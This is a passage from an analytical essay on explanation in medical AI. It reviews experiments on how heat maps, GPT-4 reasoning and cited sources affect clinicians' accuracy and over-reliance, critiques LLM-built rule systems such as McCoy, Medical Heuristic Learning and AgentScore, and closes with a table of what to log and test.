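One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age. Earlier criticism of heat maps was about whether they accurately show what a model relies on. These heat maps did point to the fault, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

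A busy doctor may still miss a fault in a program's reasoning even when the fault is visible. This is a concern for any policy that depends on clinicians checking that reasoning, including the American exemption for software whose basis a professional can review.

A rule-based program with the same bias might print "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80". A doctor would probably find this easier to question than a patch of colour over the spine, but it might also sound reasonable, because pneumonia is more common in old people. A rule with a subtler fault would be even harder to catch.

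Other experiments with image explanations have found small effects or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI brought accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

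*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how well the AI performed. In one of these, clinicians who were given explanations did better on a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But such a score can rise just because clinicians agree with the AI more often, and the review lists the same experiment among three with signs of over-reliance or a related bias.

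### Step-by-step reasoning compared with a list

The form of an explanation may matter as much as its presence. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases. Each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

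| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

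The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct when its diagnosis was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the lists, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The comparison is also rough, because the step-by-step version was wrong in only four cases. When its diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94% if the explanation was wrong, so they do not seem to have checked the steps closely.

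Some of the 12.2 points may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so doctors could have improved their scores by copying it more often.

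The experiment did not test whether GPT-4's explanations were faithful, meaning whether they described how the model reached its answers. If the gain is real, an explanation can improve doctors' decisions even when nobody knows whether it is faithful. Advocates of rule-based systems would need to show that faithful explanations improve those decisions more.

The result for lists also matters for symbolic systems, because DXplain gives doctors a ranked list and an ASP program can return several stable models. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. Under the FDA's guidance, exempt software should normally offer a list of options, the least helpful format in this experiment.

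Showing several options also did little good in a study of treatment decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases on which their model often gave poor advice. Physicians chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time without help, 47.9% when shown two or three options, and 56.3% when shown a single recommendation. Neither format was significantly better than working alone, and the difference between the two formats could also be due to chance. Always following the single recommendation would have produced only 31.8%, but physicians often moved to a treatment close to the poor recommendation instead of accepting it.

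### When cited sources make a wrong answer convincing

Rule-based programs often show the guideline or article behind a rule, and LLMs can now cite sources too. Chanda and colleagues built an LLM-based assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports about skin disease and links to what it finds in its answers. They tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw the assistant's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could then change their own answers.

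Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they were neither deferring blindly nor ignoring the advice. Both figures varied greatly with how the physicians had judged the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
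|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's correct one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct answer when the assistant was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the assistant's sources seemed supportive, physicians made better decisions if its answer was right and much worse ones if it was wrong. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the sources, so those who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a rule that cites a respected guideline but applies it to the wrong patient could mislead physicians in the same way.

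Experience appears to offer some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments in which lay people who saw explanations became more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, however, cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. Both findings are plausible, because beginners have more to gain from good advice and less knowledge with which to catch bad advice. Whether explanations help beginners overall therefore depends on how often the program is wrong.

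### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether doctors need explanations from diagnostic systems at all, since medicine has long managed without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. As *“Just” accuracy?* recounts, London considers opaque decisions commonplace in medicine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

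1. Medicine's knowledge of what causes disease is incomplete, so an explanation of why a treatment ought to work may well be false.
2. Careful testing is more reliable than such explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.
3. Patients therefore need evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate more than they need an account of how it works.
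4. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, unless there is good reason to expect some other benefit that makes up for it.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly holds that evidence of benefit justifies a treatment, whether or not anyone can explain it.

One reply is that drug trial results carry over to new settings better than AI test results do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents the objection that a model's performance can fall sharply even in another hospital in the same city. This seriously weakens the comparison with drugs, but it is mainly a reason for each hospital to test a system on its own patients. Rules and simple tables can also fail in a new hospital, as the Leeds program for abdominal pain did.

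*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares AI with X-ray machines rather than with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machines can fail. The comparison supports teaching doctors about a system's typical mistakes, which is what the Thai radiologists asked for. It lends less support to the demand for a full trace for every patient.

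Other critics appeal to fairness. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure for allocating medical resources must be explainable, however accurate it is. That argument is strongest when one patient gets something that another is refused, and it applies less directly to a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

An accurate program helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it, as defenders of readable systems also point out, but the staff who used TREWS accepted a model they did not understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians and an AI more accurate together. The experiments suggest that this sometimes happens, but they give little sign that explanations make clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

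London's standard can also apply to explanations. If a hospital gives up some accuracy for a readable system, it should have evidence that reading the system leads to better decisions.

### The comparison nobody here has made

None of these studies gave some clinicians a logical trace and others an LLM's explanation of the same advice. The closest is *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, which compares transparent with opaque assistance for professionals who score sleep recordings, but does not compare rules with LLMs.

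A direct test could use the program for ruling out pulmonary embolism. All the doctors would see the same patients and conclusions, but one group would also see a trace, another an LLM's explanation, and a third no explanation. In some cases the conclusion would be wrong because nobody had asked about estrogen. The trace would show that the program had no evidence the patient was taking it, while the LLM might leave estrogen out or write that the patient did not take it. The researchers would count how often doctors in each group asked the missing question and how often they rejected a correct conclusion.

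The trace might well do better, because it would at least contain a clue to the error. But the heat maps of the biased pneumonia model also contained a clue, and the accuracy of clinicians who saw them still fell by 9.1 points. The hypothesis that doctors rely more wisely on rule-based systems is reasonable, but no direct evidence supports it yet.

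## Language models that write rules or supply their inputs

LLMs can now do part of the human work that makes rule-based systems expensive, both writing the rules and entering each patient's findings. If readable rules still produce the diagnosis, a hospital might keep the benefits of rules at a lower cost. Developers have combined the two approaches in three ways:

- Extraction: an LLM lists the findings in a patient's notes, and a symbolic system reasons from them.
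- Rule writing: an LLM turns medical texts or patient data into rules, and a solver or an ordinary program runs them.
- Checking: an LLM proposes a diagnosis, and a separate layer tests it against rules or ties it to published sources.

### Extracting findings from notes

DXplain would benefit from automatic extraction of findings because doctors currently have to pick them out themselves. Feldman and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that an LLM can reliably extract findings from notes and map them to DXplain's vocabulary, but they give no figures.

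Extracting every finding is a better task for an LLM than choosing the relevant ones. In the comparison of DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini, doctors often disagreed about which findings were relevant, but when they marked all the findings, all three reviewers of a case identified 91% of them. Researchers could therefore score an LLM's full list against a fairly stable standard. When the cases included laboratory results, DXplain also did better with all the findings than with a selection, so extracting them all might improve its accuracy as well as save time.

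Mapping the findings also requires deciding which laboratory results count as abnormal. DXplain does not record exact laboratory values, so its developers counted a result as normal if it was within 5% of the limits of the normal range, to keep trivial abnormalities from distorting the diagnosis. Automatic mapping would need a similar explicit rule.

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, describe a system that goes all the way from a note to a diagnosis. Their example is a 58-year-old smoker whose chest feels heavy when he climbs stairs. An LLM turns the note into facts, including a normal result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A second LLM pass compares each fact with the note and would reject nausea, for example, because the patient denied it. The system then weights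 the facts and also runs them through Prolog rules, two of which look like this in simplified form:

```
stable_angina :- chest_pain, on_exertion, risk_factor,
                 not troponin_high.
heart_attack  :- chest_pain, troponin_high.
```

The program concludes that the man has stable angina, which is chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. The proof doesn't use his normal troponin result, because the rule requires only that the program has no record of a high one. If his troponin had been high and the LLM had missed it, the program would still have concluded stable angina, and the rule for a heart attack would have failed. The same thing happened in the pulmonary embolism program when a nurse forgot to ask about estrogen. The second LLM pass might not catch such an omission, because it checks only the facts that the first pass extracted.

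An LLM also writes the proof tree and the summary that the doctor reads. The summary in the example mentions the man's high blood pressure and family history, but the only risk factor in the printed Prolog program is smoking. The other two may have counted toward the weighted score, but a doctor could not tell from the summary what the proof used. Prolog could print the actual proof without an LLM.

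Fan and colleagues tested the system on a public set of computer-generated patient descriptions. The system's top diagnosis was correct 44.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o and 37.4% for the rules without weights or probabilities. The dataset's correct answers came from rule-like patterns, which probably favoured a rule-based system.

The system stores a dated copy of its knowledge base after every change, so a reviewer can find out why a diagnosis changed. The Boston hospital with the broken alerts had no such record. But the system can also add or remove symptoms in a disease's rules as new cases arrive, so a specialist who approved a rule in March might find a different one in use in June.

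### McCoy: from medical text to a diagnosis

In McCoy, a program by Gemou and Lamprou, an LLM writes the rules. The developers give it a passage about a disease and ask for rules in answer set programming (ASP). They add the patient's symptoms and test results as facts. The solver clingo then finds the diagnoses, and xclingo prints an explanation tree.

The wording of the prompt affects the rules an LLM writes. When the developers asked only for a program that diagnoses pneumonia, the LLM did not break the diagnosis into separate rules. Their improved prompt specifies the form of the rules and asks for other diseases with overlapping symptoms. It also asks for rules that link one symptom to another.

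A cut-down version with an invented pneumonia rule shows how the parts fit together:

```
symptom(cough; chest_pain; fever).
has(symptom(cough)).

diagnosis(pneumonia) :- has(symptom(cough)), has(symptom(chest_pain)).
has(symptom(B)) :- has(symptom(A)), linked_symptom(A,B).

{ add(symptom(S)) : symptom(S) }.
has(X) :- add(X).
:- not diagnosis(_).
#minimize { 1,S : add(symptom(S)) }.
```

This patient's only recorded symptom is a cough. The line in curly braces lets the solver assume unrecorded symptoms, since patient records are often incomplete. The constraint after it requires at least one diagnosis, and the last line makes the solver assume as few symptoms as possible. The solver therefore assumes chest pain and diagnoses pneumonia.

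McCoy's constraint requires a diagnosis for every patient, so the system lacks the safeguard of drawing no conclusion when no rule applies. Even a patient with a sprained ankle would receive a diagnosis, based entirely on assumed symptoms if necessary.

McCoy's accuracy was 95% for chickenpox and 100% for pneumonia and the common cold, on patient records from a public dataset. Gemou and Lamprou do not report how many patients they tested, how another method would have done, or how often the program diagnosed these diseases in people with something else. The last omission matters because a program that always answered "pneumonia" would also be right about every patient with pneumonia. The project began as two students' entry in a 2023 university research competition, and they present it as a proof of concept.

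### Reading the chickenpox tree

Gemou and Lamprou print part of McCoy's explanation for a patient with chickenpox. Rearranged to show where each symptom comes from, it reads:

```
chickenpox, because the patient has
    itching
    fatigue
    lethargy              <- fatigue
    loss of appetite
    mild fever            <- loss of appetite
    high fever            <- mild fever <- loss of appetite
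    swollen lymph nodes
```

The tree derives a high fever from a mild one, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite. Neither step is medically sound, because people lose their appetite for many reasons without having a fever, and most mild fevers never become high. The patient's record may also have listed a fever, but this explanation does not rely on it.

These links also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tree lists seven symptoms, but only four are independent of the others, because loss of appetite accounts for three and fatigue for two. The links would also lead the program to conclude that anyone who had lost their appetite had a high fever, even if a nurse had just measured a normal temperature. McCoy's facts record only what a patient has, so they contain no entry for the absence of fever that would contradict this conclusion.

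The improved prompt probably caused the problem by asking for rules that connect symptoms. It is reasonable to say that one symptom often accompanies another, but McCoy's rule treats every such link as a certainty.

As advocates of rules promise, the trace lets anyone who knows a little medicine find the faulty link, and a developer can remove it with a one-line change. The accuracy figures did not reveal the error. Gemou and Lamprou describe this chain from loss of appetite to high fever as an example of transparent reasoning and do not question the medicine, so a mistake can survive even in a published example where readers can see it.

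### Revising rules against patient data

Medical Heuristic Learning uses patient data as well as an LLM's medical knowledge. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have an LLM write a short Python program and then improve it:

1. Conventional software summarises each variable in the training data and measures how strongly it is associated with the outcome.
2. An LLM sees only the names of the variables and a description of the task. For each variable, it suggests a medical reason why it might matter, a threshold and a level of confidence.
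3. The LLM combines both sources into a first program, either a decision tree or a list of conditions with points.
4. The software runs the program on the training patients and shows the LLM a sample of its errors, including patients whom the previous version had classified correctly.
5. The LLM makes a small change, such as adjusting one or two thresholds, and the cycle repeats.
6. The software keeps every working version and selects the one that does best on a separate set of patients.

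The finished program runs without an LLM, so the same patient always gets the same answer. In one example, the first version flagged about 95% of patients who had the outcome but also about 85% of those who did not. Later edits corrected much of this imbalance, and the software selected the tenth version.

The researchers compared the method with ten others on two datasets. One was a set of blood measurements from UK Biobank, a large British health study, for predicting depression. The other was CCID, a private database of critical care patients. They emphasise a score called F1:

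F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patients with the outcome whom the program flags, FN is the number with the outcome whom it misses, and FP is the number without the outcome whom it flags. F1 can be misleading here. Half of the 1,000 test patients had the outcome, so a useless program that flagged everyone would score 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or 0.667. On the depression data, Medical Heuristic Learning never reached that score in the main comparison.

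Accuracy gives a different picture. The additive model in this table belongs to the same readable family as the one that exposed the asthma problem:

| CCID training patients | LLM-written rules: accuracy | LLM-written rules: F1 | Additive model: accuracy | Additive model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 0.685 | 58.2% | 0.566 |
| 50 | 68.0% | 0.709 | 70.3% | 0.688 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 0.710 | 74.1% | 0.733 |
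| 1,000 | 70.8% | 0.728 | 76.5% | 0.761 |
| 3,000 | 70.5% | 0.727 | 73.9% | 0.703 |

With only ten training patients, the LLM's medical knowledge helped, and its rules were more accurate than any of the ten other methods. By 50 patients, the additive model was more accurate than the LLM's rules. A hospital with several hundred records could therefore have a more accurate, readable model without using an LLM.

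Xu and colleagues also report that LLM-written rules have an advantage when one outcome is rare in the training data. When the training data covered 1,000 CCID patients, about 2% of whom had the outcome, the rules detected 76% of test patients with the outcome, while the additive model detected 1%. But the other methods flagged a patient only if the predicted risk was at least 50%, which seldom happens when the outcome is so rare in training. A developer would normally lower that threshold. The LLM also had instructions not to give nearly all patients the same answer.

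The researchers also simulated a change in how hospitals assess sepsis by replacing some of the variables and supplying only 40 new patients. The revised rules had the highest F1, at 0.685, but their accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 63% to 66% for the other updated models. The rules flagged 89% of patients with the outcome and 71% of those without it. An auditor can see every line that changed in the rules, which is not possible with a retrained neural network.

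Each branch of the program has a comment giving its medical rationale, which MYCIN's rules lacked and a doctor might welcome. But the LLM writes these comments, and the automatic checks look for problems such as syntax errors and undefined names without testing whether the medical reasoning is correct. A rule kept because it fits the data may have a plausible but false rationale.

The choice of LLM also affects the result. On the depression data, programs written with GPT-5.5 flagged 90% of people with depression and 81% of those without it, while programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 72% and 50%. An auditor who wants to know why a program flags so many people without depression would need a record of which model wrote it and the instructions that model received.

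### AgentScore's checklists

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which produces a short checklist in which every item counts one point. An LLM suggests items, and conventional software runs the statistical tests. The LLM sees summary statistics but no individual records. The software rejects an item if it predicts the outcome too poorly or overlaps too much with an earlier one, and a second LLM rejects items that make no medical sense. Another LLM assembles the checklist, and the software sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

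One checklist estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that damages the lungs. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a patient can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the expected value:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ is 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV₁ is 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

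Two points mean high risk, and a doctor can see that an FEV₁ of 30% or less reaches that score by itself because it satisfies two items. Few readers would spot an equivalent pattern in a large set of rules.

The researchers tested AgentScore on eight tasks using American hospital records. The tasks concerned deaths, length of stay and the need for particular treatments, so they were about prognosis and care more than diagnosis. These are some of the average AUCs:

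| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk (points of different sizes) | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists (one point per item, no LLM) | 0.62 |
| LLM without the statistical tests | 0.59 |

A short checklist therefore performed almost as well as the more flexible models. The gap between 0.71 and 0.59 is the best evidence that software should test an LLM's rules before anyone uses them. AgentScore also outperformed established scores on patients from outside its training data, including Canadians with cystic fibrosis after training on British patients.

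Eighteen clinicians compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. The researchers told them to assume that both were equally accurate, and two-thirds preferred AgentScore overall. The survey measured their preference between the formats and did not test whether they could find a bad item.

AgentScore also counts an item as a "no", worth no points, when the measurement is missing and the software cannot estimate it reliably. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this conservative, but on a list of danger signs it makes a patient with missing tests look safer. Anyone adapting a checklist for a hospital should add a warning for blank items. The researchers describe their scores as research products that are not for clinical use.

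### Tying an LLM's answer to sources

In the checking design, the LLM still makes the diagnosis. DeepRare, a rare-disease system that Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, uses several LLM agents to rank possible diseases and cite evidence for them. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases and accepts ordinary text, standard terms for symptoms, or genetic data. Ten specialists reviewed its references for 180 cases, with three reviewers per case, and gave the references an average accuracy score of 95.4%.

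That is a good result, because LLMs sometimes invent references. But an accurate reference may not have influenced the diagnosis, since an LLM could reach its answer from a hint in the notes and then find a real article that supports it. To test for this, researchers could remove a cited article and run the case again, as the auditors of Decision2Care did with test results. Sources can also make doctors too confident, as the dermatology experiment showed in cases where the assistant was wrong.

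DeepRare has proved hard to rerun exactly. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes an attempt to follow DeepRare's original configuration, but the researchers could not fully reproduce two components. One was PubCaseFinder, an outside tool that was temporarily unavailable in May 2026. Each case also took about 5 to 10 minutes, so the researchers left DeepRare out of a test with more than 10,000 cases, which would have taken at least a month to run one at a time. An auditor who needed to repeat an old diagnosis could face the same obstacles.

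Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a stricter system that reasons only from sources it has already retrieved and verified. They contrast it with systems that attach citations to a finished answer. Their system would first resolve ambiguous terms such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). It would then search a curated library and record the patient data, the documents it found, their versions and the answer. It would also log every update to the library, so an auditor could see which guideline was current on the day of a decision.

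This design exists only on paper, and its central requirement, that the LLM use only the retrieved documents, is difficult to enforce. A developer can instruct the LLM to do so, but what it learned in training still affects every word it writes. The log of its "inference steps" might contain only its written reasoning, which does not always show what determined the answer. Alu and Oluwadare list citation accuracy among the problems to solve.

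Rules can perform a narrower check on an LLM's advice. If an LLM recommended no further tests for a patient with chest pain, a program could block that advice unless the record contained a "no" for all eight PERC questions and a doctor's judgment that embolism was unlikely. The program could not find the right diagnosis or help with diseases for which nobody had written a check. If the same LLM had also filled in the eight answers, one misreading could cause both the bad advice and the wrong answers that let it pass the check.

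### What to log and test

In all three designs, the readable part of the system depends on an LLM whose workings nobody can read. In the pulmonary embolism example, the corrected program does not rule out an embolism until the patient's record contains an explicit "no" about estrogen. Suppose nobody has asked Ana, the patient, about estrogen, and an LLM enters the "no" because her notes don't mention contraception. The program then rules out an embolism. Its trace accurately records the program's reasoning, but that reasoning relies on an answer Ana never gave.

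Small error rates add up as well. If an LLM gets each of the eight answers right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 15% of patients will have at least one wrong answer in their record.

One safeguard is to store the passage behind each fact. Software can confirm that the passage really appears in the notes, and a doctor can click on "not taking estrogen" and see that there is nothing behind it. Other steps need their own records and tests:

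| Step | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting findings | The notes, each finding with its supporting passage, the LLM version and the prompt | Missed, invented and reversed findings, counted separately against doctors' lists |
| Matching them to a vocabulary | The original phrase, the chosen term, and phrases with no match | Abbreviations, synonyms and borderline laboratory results |
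| Writing rules | The source text or data, the prompt, every draft, and the name of the reviewer | Conflicts, gaps, and patients who have other diseases or none |
| Running the rules | The facts, the version of the rules and the full trace | Whether the same facts give the same result |
| Citing sources | The documents retrieved, their versions and the passages cited | Whether each passage supports the claim, and whether removing it changes the answer |

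Someone also has to review machine-written rules, because no specialist has vouched for them. An LLM can draft rules in minutes from articles that took INTERNIST-1's contributors weeks to read, so reviewing rules is presumably quicker than writing them by hand. But to check a rule against the evidence, a reviewer must still go back to some of those articles, and a reviewer who skims fluent, well-commented rules could easily miss an error.

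The studies of McCoy and Medical Heuristic Learning do not measure how long a proper review takes, so nobody yet knows how much labour these methods save. Researchers could measure this by giving specialists LLM-written rules with known mistakes, such as the link between appetite and fever, and recording how many mistakes they find and how long it takes.
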